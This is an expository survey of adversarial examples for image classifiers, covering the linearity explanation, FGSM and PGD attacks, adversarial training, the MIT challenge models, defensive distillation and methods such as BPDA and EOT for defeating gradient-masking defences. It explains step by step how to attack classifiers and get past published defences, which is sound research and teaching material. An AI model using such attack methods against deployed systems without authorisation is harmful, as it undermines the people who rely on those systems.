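Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too *linear*. Designers choose components such as ReLU and maxout units partly because nearly linear networks are easier to train. In a nearly linear network, thousands of tiny changes add up just as they do in the score w·x. When they moved a digit along the FGSM direction, the network's logits changed linearly over long stretches, and the wrong answers filled a wide, continuous range of step sizes rather than a set of tiny pockets.

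The linear account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues had trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST digits. They took adversarial examples for one network and enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1. These fooled a network with a different design, trained on the same half, 98% of the time, and a network trained on the other half 43% of the time. Gaussian noise of the same size caused errors on less than 3% of images. If each network resembles the linear classifier that the data would produce, separately trained networks will have similar weights and similar weaknesses, whereas it is hard to see why they would have the same random pockets.

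Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by showing a maxout network's adversarial examples to two simpler models. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which scores an image by its distance from stored reference points and is much less linear. These results support the idea that shared linear behaviour explains much of the transfer, though the researchers acknowledged that it didn't explain all of it.

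### Linear models without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found a gap in the argument. The attack's shift grows with the number of inputs, but if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the score w·x that the attack has to overcome grows at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays constant.

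They checked this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by about 50. A linear classifier had the same 2.7% error rate at both sizes. To fool it on 99% of the test digits, they needed an l2 change of 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger. Both come to roughly 0.16 per pixel, so the added dimensions had not made the classifier easier to fool.

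They also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. The images are 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and give every pixel in the right half equal weight. An attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also place that image halfway between the classes. So linearity in 10,000 dimensions isn't enough to produce adversarial examples.

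Their own explanation is that the decision boundary tilts, which brings it too close to the data. If images vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another, a boundary can lean steeply towards the second direction and still classify nearly every real image correctly. A small push in that direction then takes an image across the boundary. In one calculation, the data's variance in the second direction was a millionth of its variance in the first, and increasing the boundary's tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changed the predicted class of 0.2% of images.

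When Tanay and Griffin let linear classifiers overfit the MNIST training data, the classifiers tilted this way, and the adversarial changes became faint and noise-like, as they are for deep networks. Their toy problem refutes the claim that linearity is sufficient, but they only conjectured that deep networks tilt in the same way, and the tilting account has no comparable test on those networks.

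### Measuring how linear networks are

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity assumption directly. They wrote an algorithm that finds every point on a straight line where a network passes from one linear piece to another, and ran it on lines from test images to their FGSM versions. The lines crossed many pieces, whereas if the assumption held strictly, each image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. For a normally trained network, the median line in the FGSM direction crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction.

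The crossings mattered because the slope changed substantially. Along the line, the gradient differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. In networks trained to resist attacks, the line crossed up to five times fewer pieces than in ordinary networks, so in this experiment the more robust networks were also more linear.

These results rule out the strict version of the linear account, but FGSM can work without it because it uses only the signs of the gradient's components. If the gradient tripled in length but kept its direction, it would differ from the original by 200%, but its signs would not change, so the attack would be the same.

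### What survives

The derivation of FGSM holds whatever the true cause of adversarial examples, because it describes the linearised loss. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) also found that this linear approximation predicts a good deal about real networks. Across CIFAR-10 networks trained in several ways, the average of ‖g‖₁ almost completely determined how often attacks succeeded, even when the attacks took many steps. However, their attack budget was only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and a linear approximation is more accurate over such a short distance.

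They also corrected the claim that the worst-case shift grows with d, the number of inputs. Networks normally start training with weights proportional to 1/√d, which keeps the scores at a steady size, so the shift grows with √d. When they enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels and trained a network at each size, vulnerability did grow with √d, but the effect faded under strong adversarial training.

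A difference in weights probably explains the apparent conflict with the enlarged digits. If every pixel becomes a block of four, a classifier can give each new pixel a quarter of the original weight and be exactly as robust as before. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier seems to have learned roughly these smaller weights, since its weights looked much the same at both sizes, but ordinary network training doesn't reliably produce them.

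There is a proof that near-linearity produces adversarial examples in networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough to find them, with an l2 length roughly 1/√d of the input's. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the existence result to random networks with any fixed number of layers and attributed it to such networks being very close to linear. They left open whether networks stay close to linear after training.

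The linear account has lost ground as a full explanation of trained networks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that it doesn't explain well why many-step attacks do so much better than FGSM. They propose that networks accept far too many images as members of each class. By one measure, the images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to a class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of that class varied in about 10. Almost any image is therefore close to one that the network would put in the wrong class. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect instead that networks represent more features than their internal signals have room for, so the features interfere with one another. Both papers report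 that researchers still don't agree on what causes adversarial examples.

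## Projected gradient descent and the MIT challenge models, 2017

The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient and then moves as far as the budget allows, so it can overshoot the worst point in the ball. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single long step with many short ones, in what they called the basic iterative method. Each step moves every colour value by a small amount α along the sign of its gradient and cuts the result back to the allowed region. The attack then computes a new gradient from there. On the 0 to 255 scale, if X is the original colour value and X′ is the value after the step, the cut gives

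min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}

Kurakin and colleagues started at the original image, used α = 1 and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. That makes ten steps for a budget of 8, two more than a colour value needs to reach the edge of the ball. They chose this number by rule of thumb to limit computation. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the method fooled a standard classifier more often than FGSM at budgets below 48, but raising the budget further didn't make it more effective. They spent most of the paper testing whether adversarial examples still work after someone prints them and photographs the prints with a phone, and found that many do.

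### PGD step by step

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues, at MIT, added a random starting point and identified the procedure as a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimising under constraints. (It is "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering minus the loss.) For an image x with correct class y, the full attack works like this:

1. Add a separate random amount between −ε and ε to every colour value, and clip the result to the valid range. This is the starting point x⁰.
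2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at the current point xᵗ.
3. Move every colour value by α along the sign of its gradient: z = xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵗ), y)).
4. Cut each value of z back to within ε of the original value, and to between 0 and 1. This gives xᵗ⁺¹.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 for a fixed number of steps.
6. Restart from a new random point as often as the compute allows, and keep the worst result.

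Line 4 is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. In line 6, an image counts as robust only if every attack run fails on it. FGSM needs one gradient per image, whereas PGD with 100 steps and 20 starts needs 2,000.

### Two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, each can change by at most 1, and the loss rises by

L = δ₁ + 2δ₂ − 3δ₂²

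The gradient is (1, 2 − 6δ₂). Increasing δ₁ always helps the attacker, but increasing δ₂ helps only up to 1/3. The true maximum is at (1, 1/3), where the gain is 1.3333.

At the original image both entries of the gradient are positive, so FGSM moves both pixels by the full budget. It lands on (1, 1), where the gain is 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. PGD with α = 0.25, started at the original image for simplicity, does much better:

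| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | L | Next move of δ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | up |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | up |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | down |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.0625 | up |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | down |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.3125 | up |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | down |

From step 4 on, clipping holds δ₁ at 1, while δ₂ alternates between 0.25 and 0.5 because the fixed step carries it past 1/3 each time. A run that stops after six steps and returns its last point has a lower gain than it had at step 5, so it is better to keep the best point. A shorter step also helps, since with α = 0.125 the attack can move from 0.25 to 0.375, where the gain is 1.3281. A different start can help too. A run that begins with δ₂ at 0.1 alternates between 0.1 and 0.35, and the gain at 0.35 is 1.3325.

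In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found the same cycles in real networks. Each step depends only on the current point, so a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat itself and can stop. They ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps per image on 12 robust models. Stopping at the first repeated point left every model's robust accuracy unchanged. It saved about 90% or more of the steps on eight models, but less than 2% on two others. When PGD succeeded, it took a median of three steps on 11 of the 12 models.

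### Training on the attack's result

Mądry and colleagues used PGD for training as well as testing. Writing θ for the model's weights, they set out to find the weights with the lowest worst-case loss:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" traces its min-max formulation to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose first paper on it dates from 1939.

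For each batch of training images, adversarial training runs PGD against the current weights to raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. With the seven PGD steps that the MIT researchers used for CIFAR-10, each update takes about eight forward and backward passes instead of one. They considered restarts unnecessary during training because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

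It isn't obvious that this should work. When the weights change, a different δ may become the worst one, so the loss could fall on the old attack and rise on a new one. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, from 1967. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one image and φ(θ) its maximum over δ. If a single δ* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

So the engineer can find the worst perturbation, δ*, hold it fixed and take the ordinary training gradient. After a tiny change in the weights, searching again for a better δ would barely raise the loss, because δ* was already the best choice before the change.

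The theorem requires the allowed changes to form a closed and bounded set, which the l-infinity ball does. It also requires the loss to be differentiable in the weights for every δ, with a gradient that varies continuously. Networks with ReLU units break this second condition, and PGD doesn't find the exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They argued that training will practically never reach a point where the loss isn't differentiable, and that a local maximum is still the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update at least makes progress there. They ultimately relied on their experiments, in which the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

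*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but defends the method based on its results, at least for the kind of change used in training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) is more cautious, because the training gradient can be misleading if the attack stops far below the maximum, and in practice people usually stop it early.

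There is also a mistake in the original argument. In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues derived from the theorem that a step against the gradient at any exact maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample. A simple loss shows how this can happen. Take two weights, a and b, and let

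g = 2aδ + b, with |δ| ≤ 1

The worst-case loss is 2|a| + b. At a = b = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a maximiser. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to (a, b) is (2, 1). A training step of size η then gives a = −2η and b = −η, and the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 4η − η = 3η, however small η is. The step lowers the loss at δ = 1 but raises it at δ = −1. Lowering b alone would have reduced the worst-case loss.

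The theorem gives the gradient only when the worst δ is unique, but ties like this may be rare in real training. Latorre and colleagues proposed a training method that respects the theorem, but ordinary PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling a network's internal signals. They write that current theory can't explain this.

How well the attack searches matters more than such ties. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large CIFAR-10 network in three ways and tested each version at the usual budget:

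| Training images | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 7-step PGD | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, although worst-case accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and the network had learned to recognise the resulting patterns, a problem known as label leaking. PGD caused the same network to misclassify every test image.

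PGD training also needed larger networks. With it, the smallest MNIST networks put every image in the same class, although they could learn to classify clean digits without it. On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times wider raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%, and clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%.

### 100,000 starts for each image

Both the training and the test depend on how close PGD gets to the true maximum loss, which nobody could compute for these networks. Mądry and colleagues approached the question by measuring how much PGD's result depends on its starting point. They used five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, with both normally and adversarially trained networks. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the surrounding ball and continued every run until the loss levelled off.

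For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. Adversarial training lowered the whole range.

The runs ended at points about as far apart as points chosen at random in the ball, and their directions from the original image were nearly at right angles. In the CIFAR-10 ball, two random points are typically about 1.42 apart in l2 distance, while a corner is 1.74 from the centre. The loss dipped in the middle of the line between two end points, so these were separate peaks, though the loss at the dip was still well above the loss at a random point. Some peaks lay in directions with a negative inner product with the original gradient, so FGSM could not have reached them.

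The loss therefore seems to have many peaks of similar height, and PGD reaches one of them from almost any starting point. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, would find significantly higher maxima than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all first-order attacks.

### The models and the public challenge

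The first version of the paper, from June 2017, reported accuracies above 89% on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, and 46% on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. More thorough attacks lowered the MNIST model's accuracy from 95.6% under FGSM to 93.2% under one 40-step run of PGD and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Mądry and colleagues described the CIFAR-10 result as "still far from satisfactory".

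They also found that the MNIST model's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of those three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero until a pixel passes a threshold, so small changes to dark pixels have no effect. When they built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made it misclassify every test image.

They then invited others to break the models. For *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), they trained another copy from different random starting weights, published the code and architecture, and kept the new weights secret. They also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file so anyone could later check that they hadn't swapped the model. Entrants sent in altered versions of all 10,000 test digits. The best of these black-box attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 92.76%.

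*cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) followed the same plan, and nobody beat the organisers' own opening entry, which lowered accuracy to 63.39%. For that entry they ran PGD on the public copy, which was nearly identical to the secret model, and tried the resulting images on the secret model. When they released the secret weights in December 2017, a 20-step run of PGD on the model itself lowered its accuracy to 47.04%, 16 percentage points below the result from the public copy.

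The first white-box score for the MNIST model, released that October, was 89.62%, from 100-step PGD with 50 restarts. The organisers accepted white-box attacks on it until May 2022.

### Is PGD the strongest first-order attack?

Later attacks have lowered the two models' accuracy only slightly. In 2020 Croce and Hein attacked both with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks, and lowered accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and from 89.62% to 88.50% on the 10,000 MNIST test images. The strongest attack on the MNIST leaderboard, from August 2021, lowered accuracy to 88.00%.

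PGD could have achieved part of that small drop with more restarts. The 47.04% came from a single run for each image, and an entrant in the CIFAR-10 challenge got 45.21% by restarting PGD ten times. This accounts for 183 of the 300 extra errors. The MNIST figure already included 50 restarts.

Doldo and colleagues ran fixed-step PGD on more recent models and compared the results with the scores from RobustBench's stronger set of attacks. PGD came within one percentage point of those scores on four of five ImageNet models and within three points on CIFAR-10, but the gap was as large as seven points on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes.

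So the conjecture was a good guide for the models it was based on, but it is much weaker as a general claim because the clustering of the losses leaves several possibilities open.

Random starts can miss a high peak if few of them lead to it. Mądry and colleagues said that isolated maxima with much larger values might exist. If none of 100,000 random starts reaches a higher peak, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 starts in 100,000 lead to one. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, the region that leads to an important peak can easily be smaller than that. Suppose PGD reaches a higher peak only if 20 particular colour values all start in the upper half of their ranges. About one random start in a million meets this condition, so 100,000 starts would have only a 9% chance of finding the peak.

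The runs also all use the same search rule, so they aren't independent checks. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) reports that PGD-type attacks tend to keep moving toward the same local optimum, especially when it lies outside the ball, so successive points stay close together. A different update rule explored more widely. On defences that hide their gradients, all the runs can fail for the same reason.

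The choice of loss also matters, because peaks with nearly the same cross-entropy can lie on different sides of the decision boundary. This may explain why restarts helped so much on the MNIST challenge model, where one 100-step run left 92.52% of the images correctly classified and 50 runs left 89.62%. The other 49 runs found 290 new errors, whereas few would be expected if similar losses meant similar outcomes. Robey and colleagues object to using one surrogate loss for both attack and training. They link the practice to disappointing robustness and to "robust overfitting", in which accuracy under attack on new images falls as training continues.

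The conjecture doesn't cover attacks that use no gradients, and on MNIST one such attack did better than PGD. Croce and Hein found that a random search lowered the challenge model's accuracy to 88.56%. The two improved versions of PGD in AutoAttack each left it at 90.57%, and another version, with five restarts, left it at 89.75%. The threshold filters could be the reason. When a filter outputs zero, its gradient is also zero, so a gradient attack can't detect that a larger change to the pixel would matter. A random search can try the larger change and measure its effect.

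### What a loss curve can hide

The loss can level off below its maximum during an attack, although engineers often plot it at each step and take a flat curve as a sign that the attack has succeeded. In the two-pixel example, the best gain found stays at 1.3125 from the fifth step, though the maximum is 1.3333. Croce and Hein saw the same thing on real networks, including both challenge models. They ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum, which carries over part of the previous move, at seven fixed step sizes. The runs tended to level off at a lower loss than an attack with a shrinking step reached. Adding steps to an attack that has levelled off therefore does little to strengthen it, though it makes the attack look more thorough.

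Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, argues that similar loss curves are also weak evidence that two models are equally robust. The experiment was small, run by one researcher on one compact network design and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes. Durgule trained one model against PGD with a budget of 0.1 and another with 0.2. Over a 20-step attack, their average loss curves looked nearly the same and ended at 0.39 and 0.44. Yet at a budget of 0.2, the first model had a robust accuracy of 8.35% and the second 68.24%.

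Durgule recorded those curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two models scored 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect the curves to be similar. This makes the comparison less striking than it looks. The experiment does show that a model with a calm-looking curve at one budget can still collapse at another. Showing that curves mislead at a fixed budget would also require comparing the two models' curves at 0.2. Durgule separated the models more clearly by recording the step at which each image was first misclassified, which an average loss doesn't show.

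## Defences that hid their gradients, 2016 to 2018

An attack's loss can also stay flat because the attack has no usable gradient to follow. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences that remove useful gradients but not the adversarial examples. A simple case is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar stored image. A tiny change to the image usually doesn't affect which stored image is most similar, so the gradient is zero. Yet adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of the classifier often fool the original.

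### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that changes only how a network trains. It adds a temperature T, which divides the logits before they become probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. In defensive distillation, the engineer trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives each training image. The engineer then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when using it to classify new images.

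Papernot and colleagues expected this to help because probabilities carry more information than labels. For example, a badly written 7 might get probabilities of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, and the second network can learn from this that the two digits look alike. They also calculated that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to every pixel. They suggested that the network would stay less sensitive after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

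To test the defence, they took 100 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to get each image classified as each of the nine wrong classes. Their attack changed a few input values, at most 112, by a large amount, so it was not an l-infinity attack. Distillation at a temperature of 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and changed clean accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against FGSM, which is an l-infinity attack.

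### Why the gradient vanished

The sensitivity calculation assumed fixed logits, but training changes them. A network whose logits are divided by 100 during training can still reach confident probabilities by making them 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found roughly this on MNIST. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a network distilled at a temperature of 100. When the temperature is set to 1 after training, the division no longer offsets the larger logits.

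Suppose a classifier has four classes and gives an image logits of 10, 8, 2 and 1, with the correct class first. Multiplying all the logits by 10 or 100 leaves the prediction the same but has a drastic effect on the numbers that cross-entropy uses:

| Logits | Probability of the correct class, p | p − 1 | Probability of the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 2, 1 | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 100, 80, 20, 10 | rounds to 1 | 0 | 0.000000002 |
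| 1000, 800, 200, 100 | rounds to 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are the weights that the cross-entropy gradient puts on those two classes. After multiplication by 10, the correct class's probability is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number that close to 1 to exactly 1, so the loss becomes zero. The gradient then loses the term that would lower the correct class's logit. A tiny term for the runner-up remains, and an attack that uses only signs could still follow it.

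Distillation at a temperature of 100 multiplies the logits by about 100. The runner-up class's probability then falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The whole gradient is then exactly zero, so FGSM and PGD leave the image unchanged.

Papernot and colleagues had seen the effect in their own measurements. At a temperature of 100, the average size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. They took this as evidence that distillation made the network less sensitive to its input. But they were using 32-bit arithmetic, which starts to lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸, so the numbers are better evidence that the gradients were too small for the attack to compute accurately.

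*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, which four of the five inventors of defensive distillation co-wrote, provided another clue in February 2016. FGSM failed when the researchers computed it directly on distilled MNIST networks. When they computed it on an undistilled substitute and fed the resulting images to the distilled networks, it succeeded at every temperature they tried.

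### The logit-difference loss

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner repaired the original pixel-changing attack by dividing the logits by the temperature before computing the gradient and making two smaller changes. It then succeeded for 96.4% of targets on a distilled MNIST network, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, so distillation gave no protection against it.

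A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, offered a more general solution. They compared seven losses for targeted attacks and chose one that uses logits directly:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} zᵢ − z_t , −κ )

Here t is the target class, and the attack tries to minimise f. When f is below zero, the target has the highest logit and the attack has succeeded. The constant κ sets how far beyond that point the attack continues, and is normally zero. An untargeted attack instead raises the corresponding quantity, the margin.

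In the four-class example, with the runner-up as the target, f is 2 for the original logits and 200 after multiplication by 100. In both cases, the attack moves against the gradient of f, which lowers the first logit relative to the second. The multiplication makes this gradient 100 times longer but doesn't change its direction, and f contains no exponentials that could cause the gradient to round to zero.

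The choice of logits over probabilities also matters on networks with no defence. When Carlini and Wagner attacked an ordinary MNIST network with random target classes, attacks using the logit difference succeeded every time. Attacks using the same formula with probabilities succeeded between 44% and 74% of the time, depending on how they kept pixels within the valid range.

They built attacks for three ways of measuring a change, including the l-infinity norm. Their l-infinity attack penalises every coordinate that has changed by more than a threshold τ. Penalising only the largest change works badly, because as that coordinate shrinks, another grows past it, and the attack goes back and forth between them. Once all the changes are below τ, the attack lowers τ by 10% and searches again from the image it has reached. It stops when it can no longer get every change below the threshold.

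All three attacks succeeded on the distilled networks 100% of the time, for every target class tried. But the well-known rise from 0.5% to 100% exaggerates the difference, because an attack failed the original test if it had to change more than 112 values, whereas Carlini and Wagner counted success at any size of change. With no limit, a working attack should reach 100% on any model. The July result of 96.4% is more fairly compared with the original 0.45%, since both come from versions of the same pixel-changing attack.

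The size of the change is more informative than the 100% success rate. For a random target, the attack needed an average l-infinity change of 0.16 on an ordinary MNIST network and 0.18 on a distilled one. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average from 0.013 to 0.023. That increase is proportionally large, so Carlini and Wagner slightly overstate their case when they describe the two results as approximately equal. But 0.023 is below the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the l2 change needed.

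As a further check, Carlini and Wagner used larger values of κ to make adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence. At κ = 40, nearly all of these also fooled a distilled network. Dividing the logits by the temperature did not make FGSM effective again, and they couldn't explain why.

Later attacks adopted the logit difference. Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021) chose it over cross-entropy in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* because saturation affects it less. The difference still grows with the logits, but a scale-free loss in AutoAttack corrects this. The Carlini-Wagner attack itself is still used as a test, for instance by Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*.

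### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that other defences repeated distillation's mistake. They examined nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine argued for robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof, and seven relied on gradient masking. Within the limits each paper had set for the attacker, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

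For four of the defences, the accuracy under attack fell as follows:

| Defence | Data and limit | Defenders' figure | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, alone | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, l-infinity 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
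| Input transformations | ImageNet, an l2 limit | over 60% | 0% |

The two papers that didn't rely on masking both used adversarial training. The PGD-trained model from Mądry's group kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, in line with its published claim. The other paper had claimed only 16% accuracy at about half that budget, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't push accuracy below that figure either.

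Thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse. The combination scored 30%, while adversarial training alone scored 47%. The defenders had trained against a weak attack designed for their encoding, so the network never learned to resist a strong one. PixelDefend added nothing to an adversarially trained classifier.

### Gradients that are missing or wrong

Athalye and colleagues sorted the masking into three forms. In the form they call shattered gradients, part of the defence has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding with ten levels, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, because the value is above six of the thresholds 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. A value of 0.69 gives the same code, because the code changes only at the thresholds. Its derivative is therefore zero between thresholds and undefined at each one.

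Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker estimate gradients that a defence hides. The forward pass of a gradient computation runs the image through the model to get the output, and the backward pass works back through the layers to find how the output depends on the image. BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it replaces the part that has no useful gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For thermometer encoding, the replacement is a set of ramps that rise steadily after each threshold.

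Many defences clean up an image before classifying it. If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, then g(x) is close to x, so the attack can treat the derivative of g as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

For example, suppose g rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. A pixel of 0.52 becomes 0.5, and a very small change to the pixel leaves that output the same, so the true derivative is zero. BPDA takes the classifier's gradient at 0.5 and uses it to move the original pixel. If the gradient points upward, repeated steps can take the pixel from 0.52 to just past 0.55, where g rounds it to 0.6 instead. That change of just over 0.03 fits within a budget of 0.031.

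Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass has to stay exact, because using the smooth replacement there would mean attacking a different model. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement in both directions, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

### Gradients that change at random

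Some defences use random numbers each time they classify an image. One of the ICLR defences enlarged each ImageNet picture from 299 pixels across to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at a random position in a frame 331 pixels across, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The defenders tested an attack on a small, fixed set of these combinations and called an attack on many more "computationally impossible".

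But an attack doesn't have to try every combination. It can draw a few at random for each step and average their gradients, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

where t is the random transformation. To see why averaging helps, suppose that the average gradient for one pixel is 0.2 and that the randomness adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient then has the right sign only 58% of the time. An average of 10 has the right sign 74% of the time, and an average of 100 about 98%.

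With EOT, accuracy on the resized images fell from 32.8% to 0.0%. Athalye and colleagues counted the attack as successful only if the classifier misclassified the altered image ten times out of ten, so luck can't explain the result. The defenders' own attack had found changes that worked for its fixed set of combinations but not for new ones.

Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some of the network's internal units. Its inventors had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step of their attack and fixed a numerical problem caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

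The strongest input transformations masked their gradients by being both random and non-differentiable. One of them, image quilting, rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with BPDA and EOT together. They noted that the defence might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the quilting works, though that would be a weaker claim than the one they tested.

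### Gradients that vanish or explode

A defence that runs many computations in sequence behaves like an extremely deep network. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of all the steps together. If each of 1,000 steps has a slope of 0.9, the product is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If each has a slope of 1.1, the product is about 10⁴¹, which is too large for 32-bit arithmetic to hold.

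PixelDefend uses a model of natural images to replace an input with a more probable image nearby. Its inventors dismissed an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation needed to obtain them. BPDA avoids both difficulties by skipping the replacement step's long sequence of computations on the backward pass.

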